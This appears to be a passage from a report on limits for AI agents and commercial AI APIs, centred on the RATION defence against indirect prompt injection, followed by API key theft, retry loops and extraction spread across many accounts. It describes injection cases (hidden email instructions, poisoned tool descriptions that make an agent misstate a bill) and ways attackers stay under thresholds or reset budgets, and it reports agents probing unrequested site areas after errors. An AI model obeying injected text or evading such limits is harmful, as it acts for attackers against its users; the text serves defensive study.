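
An operator can avoid most of this by publishing a fixed ceiling and choosing reviews at random. Suppose the ceiling is 100 actions an hour and staff review a random 10% of the hours in which each account is active. An attacker would be active for an average of ten hours up to and including the first review, and so could take at most 1,000 harmful actions on average. This holds for any pattern of activity, if reviewers recognise the misuse and close the account at once. But reviewing 10% of hours for 10,000 active customers means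 1,000 reviews an hour, nearly all of honest customers, so this is practical only where accounts are few or the possible harm is large.

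## RATION: limits on AI agents learned from past tasks

An AI agent can take dozens of actions before a person reviews any, so random reviews may come too late. Software that enforces limits during the task can act sooner. One example is RATION, a framework that Du and colleagues released in October 2026. It learns its limits from past tasks.

All eleven authors list an affiliation with Perplexity, an AI company that runs agents for its customers, and some also belong to Purdue or Rutgers University. Perplexity benefits if customers believe that agents can be made safe without becoming less useful. The same team ran all the comparisons with rival defences. It has published its code, but no outside group appears to have repeated the tests.

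### Indirect prompt injection

RATION is mainly a defence against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to sort the morning's email. One message contains an instruction to send the finance team's emails to an outside address and then delete the message. The agent may treat this as part of its job. It uses the user's account, so the request reaches the mail system as an ordinary one from someone with permission to make it.

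SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, an article sponsored by a security vendor, says the best-known examples are still research demonstrations. But it cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Many defences check each action separately, so they can miss harm that builds up from actions that each pass the check. Du and colleagues describe an agent with permission to restart a service. It reads a false log entry with instructions to restart the service repeatedly. If each restart takes two minutes, 30 restarts an hour keep the service down continuously, even though an administrator would approve any single restart.

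### Limits from the user's request

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and turns any limits in it into rules. A rule may restrict a value, such as the recipient of an email. It may cap a single action, such as a transfer of at most $200, or a total, such as three emails. If a user writes "Email the report to Alice, using at most two messages", the software blocks an email to anyone else and a third email to Alice.

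The model that writes the rules receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions hidden in emails or web pages that the agent opens later can't change the rules.

These limits are fixed for the whole task, but they exist only if the user stated them. A user who writes "Do what the attached email asks" has given no recipient or spending limit. Du and colleagues tell the model not to invent any, because the agent may legitimately need details it finds along the way. RATION also drops these limits if the model twice produces output that the software can't use, and the task then proceeds with only the limits learned from earlier tasks.

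### Limits from earlier tasks

To learn those limits, a language model first sorts past requests into a few categories by purpose. For a telecom company, the categories are answering questions about forum posts, reviewing an account, sending a notification about an account, and a fallback for all other requests.

For each category, RATION lists every tool that the agent used in past runs without attacks. An agent that is reviewing an account can't send an email if no earlier account review involved sending one. It also records three quantities for each run:

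- the number of tool calls;
- the number of "write or execute" calls, which change stored data or contact an outside party;
- the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces.

The 95th-percentile threshold for each quantity is the 95th-lowest value when there are 100 past runs, and the highest value seen when there are fewer than 20. A request in the fallback category may use any tool, and its thresholds are the highest of any category in that field of work. Unusual requests therefore get the loosest limits, which helps honest users with unusual needs but also helps an attacker who targets one of them.

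This is mainly a context-set limit. Each count is a cumulative budget, so an attacker gains nothing by working slowly. But the counts reset to zero with each new task, so an attacker who plants the same instruction in documents that an agent reads during 50 separate tasks gets a new allowance in each one.

### What happens at a threshold

During the task, a program that doesn't use a language model checks every tool call before it runs. If a call breaks one of the user's limits or uses an unlisted tool, the program blocks it and reports the broken rule to the agent. If a call would exceed a learned threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reread the original request and decide whether the action is necessary. The agent can drop the action or propose it again. Meanwhile, the program raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't interrupt the agent repeatedly at the same level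 of activity.

Suppose the threshold is eight write or execute calls. The program holds the ninth and raises the threshold to 12. If the agent insists, the ninth call goes through, and the next hold comes at the thirteenth. After five holds, the threshold is about 7.6 times its original value and the agent can make 60 calls. After 12 holds, it can make more than 1,000.

Unlike a reactive limit, which tightens when it detects a sign of danger, RATION's limit loosens. Du and colleagues describe no hard ceiling on the learned counts, so the thresholds can't guarantee that harm stays below a fixed amount. The thresholds work only if the reminder changes what the agent does. An agent that has already mistaken an attacker's instruction for part of its task may make the same mistake again.

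A hard ceiling would be easy to add. For example, the program could stop the agent at three times the original threshold (24 calls here) and require the user's approval for more. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user what to do about a breach when one is present, but their tests did not include a user.

### Results on four benchmarks

The researchers tested RATION on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks and attacks. The hardest, DTap, covers 14 fields of work, including finance, medicine and customer service, and an automated attacker generated its attacks. The agent used GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the others.

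The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does what the user asked. *Benign utility* is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent does what the user asked.

| Benchmark | Attack success without defence | With RATION | Utility under attack without defence | With RATION | Benign utility without defence | With RATION |
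|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

The near-zero results are less impressive than they look, because a company could have got the same protection against those attacks by switching to GPT-5.4. Du and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 because attacks on GPT-5.4 without any defence succeeded in none of the AgentDyn runs and only 0.2% of the AgentDojo runs. GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable on ASB, where 43.2% of attacks succeeded, but RATION's result there is for GPT-4.1.

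Other researchers have reached very low attack success rates with simple methods. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a filter between the agent and its tools and cut the rate to zero or the lowest level possible. They ask in their subtitle whether the field needs stronger benchmarks.

DTap therefore provides the better evidence, and about one in six attacks in it still succeeded on average. Results varied widely by domain. In customer service, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0%, but in medicine it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%, and in legal work from 56.7% to 34.7%. In coding it halved to 35.3%, while utility under attack dropped from 97.5% to 85.4%. One likely reason is that some tools accept free-form commands, a limitation Du and colleagues list. If a single tool can run any command, a rule about which tools the agent may use restricts the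 agent very little.

RATION also lowered attack success for four other models on DTap. The average over the 14 fields fell from 58% to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 27% to 13% for Kimi K3, from 24% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 25% to 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The cost of rival defences

Several of the 13 other defences stopped more attacks than RATION on at least one benchmark, usually because they left the agent able to do very little. Tool Filter picks a small set of tools at the start, based on the user's request. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of untrusted text. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if the outside text had less influence, and DRIFT updates its rules as the task proceeds.

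| Defence | DTap attack success | DTap benign utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| AttriGuard | 26.6% | 70.0% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | 29.2% | 67.5% | 5.4% | 36.7% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

On AgentDyn, an agent with Tool Filter completed no tasks, though no attacks on it succeeded. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, so a defence that locks in the tools or the plan at the start will do poorly. RATION lets the agent choose its own steps within the limits.

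The competing systems might perform better if their own designers implemented them. Du and colleagues used published code where they could but had to reimplement some systems, and for DTap they used a version of CaMeL that only approximates how data moves through the program.

Defences also use extra computing. On DTap's telecom tasks, RATION raised total token use by a third, from 1.63 million to 2.17 million, compared with 2.95 million for DRIFT and 4.29 million for another defence, Progent. Most of RATION's checks need no language model. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence that looks for the cause of suspicious actions during the task, raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

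Training the model to resist injection may work better than RATION where it is possible. On AgentDojo with Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded in 3.4% of runs with RATION and 1.9% with a version of the model that researchers had trained to ignore injected instructions. The trained version also completed 82% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 52% with RATION. Using both cut attack success to 0.5%.

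### Which limits stopped the attacks

Du and colleagues added RATION's limits one at a time to test whether learning from past tasks helps. The overall results don't show this because RATION combines several kinds of limit.

| Limits in force | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility under attack | AgentDyn benign utility | DTap telecom attack success | DTap telecom benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
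| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% | 42.3% | 75.5% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 17.2% | 71.8% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 14.7% | 71.8% |
| Plus learned tool list | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 6.4% | 70.0% |
| Plus learned thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% | 6.4% | 72.7% |

Attack success on AgentDyn fell by 52.3 percentage points. Limits derived from the user's request accounted for 44.6 of those points, the learned tool list for 3.2, and the learned thresholds for 4.5. The thresholds stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else, but none on the telecom tasks.

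The thresholds came in the last row, so they could only stop attacks that the other limits had missed. They might stop many more if they were the only defence, as they nearly are when a user's request contains no explicit limits. Du and colleagues did not report testing the thresholds alone.

The thresholds also seem to have made the agent less useful to honest users. Benign utility on AgentDyn fell from 70.0% to 63.3% when they took effect. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks without attacks, so this is a difference of four tasks and could be chance. But over five repetitions of the whole experiment, benign utility averaged 69.3% with no defence and 61.7% with all of RATION's limits, so the full system probably does lower it on these tasks.

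Whether the thresholds are worth the additional failed tasks depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks like AgentDyn's and one in 1,000 contains an attack. If the figures in the table are accurate, the thresholds would prevent between four and five successful attacks and cause about 6,700 more tasks to fail, or about 1,500 for each attack prevented. The limits from the user's request would cause about 74 more tasks to fail for each attack prevented. If one task in ten contained an attack, the figure for the thresholds would fall to about 15.

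An operator might accept 1,500 failed tasks if a successful attack could empty a company's bank account, since users can often retry a failed task. Accepting that many would be unreasonable for an agent that books restaurant tables.

### How much the learned numbers matter

The choice of threshold made little difference. On AgentDyn, attack success was 1.1% with thresholds at the 80th percentile of past runs, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the highest value ever seen. Benign utility was 66.7%, 63.3% and 61.7%, respectively. Utility was highest at the 80th percentile, the strictest threshold, even though stricter thresholds should interrupt more benign work. The differences are small enough to be noise, and an unnecessary hold may do little harm because the agent can propose the action again.

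Separate limits for each category of task didn't help much either. With one policy for all the tasks in a field, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on AgentDyn instead of 1.4%, and 7.5% of the time on the telecom tasks instead of 6.4%. Benign utility was the same on AgentDyn and about one point lower on the telecom tasks. So a much cruder limit, closer to a fixed cap, would have provided nearly all the protection. A fuller comparison would include a true fixed cap that blocked every call above it.

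RATION also needs a history of past runs. When Du and colleagues replaced the real history with runs on requests invented by GPT-5.4, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed fewer honest tasks. Benign utility fell from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB and from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn. A likely reason is that the invented requests didn't require some tools that real users need, so those tools were missing from the learned list.

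A company with a new agent would first have to collect real data while the agent is already at work. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents.

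A company's own logs may also contain attacks that nobody has noticed, whereas all the past runs in the experiments were free of attacks. If a category has 15 past runs and a hidden attack made 90 write calls in one of them, the threshold becomes 90. With a longer history, attacked runs would control the threshold only if they made up more than 5% of the total. A longer history doesn't protect the tool list, because a single past use puts a tool on it.

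### Mistakes without an attacker

Limiting activity can also help when an agent causes harm without any attacker. Du and colleagues tried RATION on two scenarios from Agent Meltdowns, a set of tests in which ordinary errors lead agents to behave unsafely. In one, a web page the user named doesn't exist, and in the other, a website rejects the agent's requests because the agent has made too many. An agent may respond by probing parts of the site the user never mentioned.

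With GPT-5.4 and no defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of the runs with a missing page and 11.1% of those with a refusal. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in either kind of run, and it completed every task in matching runs that had no errors. With DRIFT, the best rival, the agent still did something unsafe in 25.0% of the runs with a missing page.

These tests are small, with 12 tasks for the missing page and 18 for the refusal. If RATION's true failure rate were 20%, it would still have about a 7% chance of no failures in 12 tasks. Another language model judged which actions were unsafe.

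Du and colleagues credit the cumulative thresholds with stopping the probing, since each attempt to open another address looks reasonable and only the total is suspicious. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the other limits, and a rule that the agent may open only the address in the user's request would also stop the probing.

### Attacks designed to beat RATION

DTap's attacks were not tailored to RATION, whereas real attackers adapt to the defences they face. SC Media cites a study in which human attackers got past all 12 defences they tried. Du and colleagues therefore used the telecom tasks to test three attacks that took account of how RATION works.

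The first was a fixed text that targeted the weakness in the holds. It told the agent to answer yes and repeat the call if a checkpoint asked whether the action was necessary. The other two were automated and could run the agent up to 200 times per task, rewriting the attack each time based on what the agent did and which calls RATION stopped. One was PAIR, an existing method in which a language model repeatedly revises the attack text. The other searched through many variations and kept the best.

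| Attack | No defence | RATION | RATION with protected tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap's own attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Fixed text about the checkpoint | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The fixed text rarely worked, even against an undefended agent, so this result is little evidence of whether an agent would insist on a held call. RATION failed two or two and a half times as often against the automated attacks as against DTap's own attacks.

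Every automated attack that succeeded against RATION changed a tool's description, the text the agent reads to learn what the tool does. In one case, the user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description to round amounts up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer, received the correct figure of $75.89, and told the user that the bill was $80.00.

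RATION assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so Du and colleagues did not design it to stop these attacks. When they restored the original descriptions before each task and let the attackers start again, both methods succeeded in only 1.2% of runs.

This probably also explains why the learned thresholds made no difference on the telecom tasks. Restoring the descriptions stopped all of DTap's own attacks, so every attack that had got past RATION depended on altered descriptions. If most of them made the agent give a false answer, as in the billing example, they would have added few or no tool calls, and counting calls couldn't detect them.

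The billing example also shows that an agent can do harm without exceeding any count. How much harm it can do this way is still unknown, because the tests were not designed to measure it. The tests used only tasks where the thresholds had made no difference, so the 1.2% reflects the limits from the user's request and the tool list. The attackers also stopped at their first success and had no reason to see how much more harm they could do.

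In the earlier work on water plants, researchers measured the most damage an attacker could do without setting off an alarm. A similar test of RATION would credit the attacker with every harmful action before the first hold. For example, if account notifications have a threshold of 11 write or execute calls and the user's task needs four, the attacker can use the other seven without a hold. One email with the customer database attached could do far more harm than seven small changes to a calendar.

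Du and colleagues found that attacked runs on AgentDyn used more tool calls, more write or execute calls and more tokens than the same tasks without an attack. But those attackers had no reason to keep usage low. An attacker who knew about the thresholds could choose a goal that takes one call, or tell the agent to skip part of the user's task so the run stays under them.

### Weighing actions by risk

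The learned thresholds count every write or execute call equally, much as a lockout rule does with wrong passwords. The 2004 JASON proposal would have given each access its own risk value. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes part of the way by giving each tool a penalty of 0, 1 or 4. The gap between 1 and 4 is large so that the software chooses a short series of reversible actions over one that can't be undone. But the penalties don't solve the problem of harmless actions adding up. According to the paper, a tool that is safe by itself may be dangerous in combination with others, and the penalties don't capture this.

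*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a risk score for each step with a budget for the whole task. Fixed rules and a language model score each step, and the software subtracts the score from the budget. Before each new step, the software samples several possible outcomes and checks whether the worst of them would fit within the remaining budget. The task ends when the budget runs out.

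Suppose five units of the budget remain, and the software samples ten outcomes of the next step. Nine would use one unit and the other would use 12. The average is 2.1, which is within the budget. But the average of the worst two is 6.5, which exceeds it, so the software would not allow the step as proposed. The actual method gives the most weight to the very worst outcomes. Unlike RATION's thresholds, this budget doesn't grow when the agent insists, so it is a hard limit, though only on estimated risk.

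Under indirect prompt injection, this method cut attack success from 45.5% to 14.0% with Llama3-70B and from 23.8% to 17.1% with Qwen2-72B, where it was just below the best rival defence's 17.5%. The models and rival defences differ from those in RATION's main tests, so the results don't show which system is better.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running total of costs, permissions and repeated unsafe attempts across a user's successive requests. This would address the problem that RATION gives an attacker a fresh allowance with every task. The system also has fixed rules, including budget limits, and a learned risk score that can lead to stricter treatment.

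A more reactive limit would need software that detects danger while the agent is working. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts where a proposed action will lead, based on everything the agent has done so far, and holds or blocks the action if the risk is too high. Other detectors learn what normal runs look like. *TraceAegis* (2025) does this using only a record of the agent's tool calls, so a company can use it without seeing the agent's instructions or reasoning.

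False positives could make some of these detectors unusable as triggers for tighter limits. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that *TraceAegis* is accurate but needs labelled examples for each kind of task, and that another detector wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. A limit that tightened whenever that detector raised an alarm would slow down two out of three harmless tasks.

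## Limits on commercial AI services: a stolen key, a retry loop and many accounts

Commercial AI services mostly avoid this problem because their main limits are on requests, tokens or spending, and don't depend on a judgement about behaviour. A developer who builds a product on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually pays by the token. Each request includes an API key that the company uses to bill the developer, so anyone who copies the key can spend the developer's money.

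### Speed limits, spending caps and alerts

Providers limit speed and spending separately. A speed limit restricts requests or tokens per minute, and a program that hits it can slow down and retry. A spending cap blocks requests once the month's bill reaches a set amount, and retrying doesn't help. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, a spending alert sends a message but doesn't stop requests.

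Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026), a guide for web developers, lists the caps that the three companies offered in October 2026. Customers have to set their own caps, while the provider's ceiling applies automatically.

| Provider | Monthly caps a customer can set | Provider's own monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For the organisation or one project | $500 on the entry tier |
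| Anthropic | For the organisation or one workspace | Depends on the usage tier |
| Google (Gemini) | For one project | From $250 to $100,000 or more |

Providers can change how a spending cap works. In May 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI cap that rejected further requests, because a popular public demo could no longer bankrupt its owner. OpenAI later described the monthly budget as a "soft" threshold above which requests continued, as quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. It brought hard caps back on 22 July 2026, according to the software vendor Torii's blog post *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026).

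Rate limits mainly protect capacity. Amazon sells a gateway that sits between a company's AI agents and the models and tools they use. The gateway counts a request as one unit whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds, according to Amazon's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*. It also "fails open", meaning it lets requests through if it can't check the limit. This keeps honest users working during a fault, but Amazon warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security.

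Two Gemini customers have described how much a thief can spend within a rate limit. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, someone used a customer's key to send over a billion requests in about a month. Google refused 99% of them, and the remaining 1% cost $6,909. In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a Polish company that runs a taxi dispatch service reports 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes. About a third failed, probably because of rate limiting, and the rest cost about two cents each. A request rate that Google's computers can handle may cost far more than a small customer can afford.

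### Limits that depend on the customer

Amazon's gateway lets a company set different limits for different roles. In Amazon's example, each basic user gets 20 requests a minute, each advanced user gets 60, and basic users can't use certain models. These context-set limits cover an agent's actions only if the agent passes on the identity of the user it works for. If the agent logs in as itself, the company has to add a separate limit for the agent.

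Google's monthly spending ceiling for Gemini depends on payment history. According to Google's *Billing* guide, a new paying account can spend $250 a month. The ceiling rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. After the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed, it ranges from $20,000 to more than $100,000. This limit adapts to risk, but a history of payments is mainly evidence that the customer will pay the next bill, and poor evidence that the customer is the person using the key.

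Google also suspends a project when it thinks someone has hijacked it. One customer reproduced a suspension notice in *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*. Google told the customer that a stranger had probably found a key the customer had published by accident, but the customer still had to ask which usage patterns had triggered the suspension.

Suspending a project in response to a correct alarm can also hurt the victim. In *Appeal* (2026), an independent developer exposed a key for a few hours, and a thief used it to spend about $1,924 overnight on an account where daily spending was normally at most $5. Google suspended the project, so the developer had to appeal to get it back as well as to get a refund.

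### The stolen key

In February 2026 a thief used the Gemini API key of a three-person software company in Mexico to generate images and text. The company usually spent about $180 a month, but the thief ran up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who said the bill could bankrupt the company. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that Google's representative said customers were responsible for protecting their own keys.

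Daily charges rose from about $6 to about $41,000, nearly 7,000 times as much. The developers' figure of a 455-fold spike is lower because it compares two days of theft with a whole month of normal use. Almost any spike detector would have flagged the increase. At the time, customers could set request quotas and receive budget alerts, but the developers complained that there were no spending caps for individual services and no automatic freeze when usage looked abnormal.

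To compare these controls, suppose the thief spent money at a constant rate, about $1,715 an hour or $29 a minute. Suppose also that the company had already spent $60 that month and that every automatic control took ten minutes to act, about the maximum delay Google gives for its project caps. The spike detector fires when spending exceeds $10 in an hour, 40 times the normal average.

| Control | Amount stolen |
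|---|---|
| None | $82,314 |
| Monthly cap of $360, twice normal spending | $586 |
| Monthly ceiling of $2,000 | $2,226 |
| Monthly ceiling of $20,000 | $20,226 |
| Monthly ceiling of $100,000 | $82,314 |
| Spike detector that pauses the account | $296 |
| Spike detector that emails the owner, who acts eight hours later | $13,729 |

The strict cap and the automatic detector both prevent more than 99% of the loss. The detector does slightly better because this thief spent so fast. A thief who spent $9 an hour would never trigger the detector and could take $4,320 in 20 days, while the $360 cap would stop them after about $300.

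How a provider responds to detected fraud matters more than which of these two controls it uses. The news site dev.ua lists a complaint from a customer who says that Google detected $975 of fraud on their account and sent one email at 11 pm, after which the bill grew to $18,596. If this is accurate, most of the charges came after Google had detected the fraud.

Even an enforced cap can take effect late. In the table, ten minutes of delay accounts for nearly half the loss under the $360 cap. The thief in the Polish case spent about $155 a minute, so the same delay would have cost about $1,550. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a customer who had set a cap of €600 reports a bill of €1,006.55. OpenAI warns in *Spend limits* that a small amount of extra usage can get through after a customer reaches a cap.

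A strict cap can also hurt honest users. Once spending reached the cap, the company's own product would stop working until the next month or until someone raised the cap, even if the spending came from a sudden rise in popularity. A company that can't survive an $82,000 bill should probably accept the risk of an outage.

### What Google changed

On 16 March 2026, about a month after the theft, Google introduced project spending caps for Gemini. Stephen and Babar (2026) announced them in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, together with the monthly ceilings for whole accounts. Customers must pay for anything spent during the ten-minute delay. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) connects the change to a billing error seven months earlier, which had left some developers with mistaken bills of more than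 $70,000, so the theft may not have been the reason for it.

Setting a project cap would have prevented nearly all of the Mexican company's loss. The automatic ceiling would have helped much less. A customer who pays $180 a month has paid more than $1,000 after six months and then qualifies for a ceiling of at least $20,000, 111 times their monthly bill. Depending on the exact ceiling, a thief could take anywhere from about a quarter of what this one took to all of it.

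Google also raises the ceiling automatically as an account spends more. In May 2026 several customers reported that their limits had risen this way while thieves were using their keys, in some cases to as much as $100,000, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026). Learned limits have the same weakness. Google could avoid it by asking the customer to confirm each increase, though this would briefly interrupt businesses that are really growing.

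Prepayment is a firmer limit. New Gemini customers normally buy credit in advance, and their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. The balance is a cumulative budget, so a customer with $50 of credit would lose that $50 plus whatever the thief spent during the delay. Google deducts the excess from the customer's next purchase. However, Google recommends turning on automatic reloading to avoid interruptions, which removes most of the protection unless the customer also sets a monthly limit on reloads.

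Google has also restricted what a stolen key can do. Some older keys for services such as Google Maps could be used to run Gemini, with the account owner charged for it. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop blames this for a $14,000 bill and quotes an email in which Google required customers to restrict such keys by 19 June 2026. A thief who copies a key restricted to Maps can't spend anything on Gemini, however high the account's spending ceiling.

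### The retry loop

A spending limit can also fail when the person using the key is authorized to use it. SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend* describes a company that uses a language model to review contracts, at a cost of $1.58 each, and offers the service to AI agents. On a Friday evening, an agent times out waiting for a response and retries, and by Monday morning it has submitted the same contract 1,000 times. If this happens with 1,000 contracts, the bill is about $1.6 million. Every request has valid credentials and stays within the rate limits.

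This appears to be an illustration. SD Times names no company and gives no date, and the total is simply $1.58 × 1,000 × 1,000. The newsletter apidays' *Community Spotlight* calls it "an example" shared by Derric Gilling. But Zuplo, which sells software for limiting such requests, presents it in *API Cost Protection* as a real incident from early 2026.

The numbers also make the story a less convincing example of a slow leak. If the weekend lasts 62 hours, each contract goes through review about 16 times an hour and costs about $25 an hour. One contract at that rate could easily pass unnoticed, but 1,000 would produce more than four reviews a second and cost about $25,000 an hour. Unless the company normally works at that scale, a spike detector would flag it within minutes. The argument against speed limits therefore works better for one contract, which would waste $1,580 over the weekend.

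Suppose the company allows each contract 20 reviews an hour. The agent submits only 16 an hour, so it can continue indefinitely without reaching the limit. As SD Times points out, the problem here is waste, and a speed limit measures only throughput.

A cumulative budget for each contract would stop the loop. With a budget of five attempts, or $7.90, the agent would run out after about 19 minutes. Even if all 1,000 contracts used up their budgets, the total cost would be $7,900, about 0.5% of the amount in the story. Few honest users would notice the limit, because a contract that fails five times in a row probably needs a person to look at it.

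A monthly cap of $10,000 would also have stopped the full batch, after about 24 minutes plus any delay, but it would have stopped every other contract review for the rest of the month. A budget for each contract stops only the work that has gone wrong. Torii notes that Amazon can cap a single run of an agent, while Google caps the monthly total. Google's cap may be less reliable for agents, since Google warns that long agent sessions can overrun it.

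SD Times suggests keeping the running total for each *session*, a connected series of requests from one agent. The software would also look for repeated requests and unusually fast spending, and shut the agent down above a fixed total. In one example, an agent has sent 127 identical requests and spent $200. Repetition is a good risk signal because an agent rarely has a legitimate reason to send the same contract 127 times. But an agent that starts a new session after each failure would get a new budget every time, as happens with each new task under RATION, so counting by contract would be safer.

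*I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which charges accumulated steadily. Yue had built a demonstration website that used Gemini to invent a new page, with new links, for each visitor. Google's own web crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine, kept following the links. This used about $20 of Gemini tokens a day through July, and Yue noticed only after seeing a $600 charge on a credit card statement.

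The crawler ran up the charges without anyone stealing a key or attacking the site. Its visits were spread evenly through the day, so after the first day there was no spike to detect. A monthly cap of $100 would have stopped the spending after five days, but it would have allowed another $100 the next month. A single prepaid balance would be better for a demonstration that its owner has stopped watching.

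### Misuse spread over many accounts

A thief with many stolen keys can take a lot of money without causing a spike on any of them. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Google's research on criminals who resell stolen access to AI models. One service offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Some victims have lost more than $100,000 in a day, so these thieves are often not careful, but a patient reseller could take only a little from each victim.

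The next table applies the earlier controls to all three patterns. Each account's honest use comes to $6 a day. Each has a monthly cap of $360 and a spike detector that pauses the account when spending exceeds $10 an hour. The steady drain is the $20 a day from Yue's website, and the patient reseller takes $5 a day from each of 1,000 accounts.

| Pattern of misuse | No limit | Spike detector | Monthly cap |
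|---|---|---|---|
| $1,715 an hour for two days | $82,314 | $296 | $586 |
| $20 a day for 30 days | $600 | $600 | $277 |
| $5 a day on each of 1,000 accounts for 30 days | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

In the last row, each account spends $330 in the month and never reaches its cap. A customer could choose a lower cap, but one low enough to stop this would be close to normal spending, so an ordinary busy month could shut down the product. A careful customer might notice that the bill had nearly doubled, but the provider is in a better position to notice because it can see all 1,000 accounts change at once.

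Spending caps are even less useful when the person misusing the service is willing to pay. In *model extraction*, also called distillation, someone sends a model large numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* reports that Google warned about such attacks in February 2026. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that Google blocked attempts by private companies and researchers around the world throughout 2025. Each question may be harmless on its own. The provider bears the loss, so a cap that protects the customer's budget does not help.

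Google applies its monthly spending ceiling to all the keys and projects under one billing account combined, so an extractor can't raise it by creating more keys. But each billing account has its own ceiling, so an extractor with 1,000 new accounts, each limited to $250 a month, could buy $250,000 worth of answers a month. If Google halved the ceiling, the extractor would need 2,000 accounts to buy the same amount, and every honest new customer could spend only half as much.

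The provider therefore has to look for connections between accounts, much as a card network counts attempts across thousands of shops. It might group accounts that share payment details, were opened at about the same time or send similar questions. If each of the 1,000 accounts sends 1,000 questions a day from one template, each account's volume may look ordinary, but the combined million would stand out. The extractor can respond by varying the wording and the payment details, so grouping accounts makes extraction harder but not impossible.

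*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists spreading queries over many false identities as one way users can defeat controls on AI services. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing models in use and found that companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them. But he concludes that they are ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the service cooperates. An organisation that can open and manage thousands of convincing accounts may well exceed that level.

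Grouping accounts can also produce false positives. Students who all paste in the same homework question resemble an extractor's accounts, and so do employees whose company pays for all their accounts with one card. To compare questions, the provider also has to analyse what customers write. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy more directly than monitoring model training.

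Identity checks would make false accounts more expensive, but Ansari points out that providers designed such checks for a few large customers and would have to adapt them to huge numbers of small automated requests. A provider could spare most customers by checking only those who spend above a threshold. But if the threshold were $200 a month, the extractor could avoid the check by using 1,250 accounts at $200 each instead of 1,000 at $250.

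## Whether AI agents stay under the limits they meet

Someone who spreads spending over 1,250 accounts to avoid an identity check knows where the threshold is. An AI agent that stops just short of a limit may have no such aim. Suppose a company caps an agent at 100 requests an hour and finds that it makes between 95 and 99 in most hours. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The agent, or the software around it, knows the limit and obeys it.
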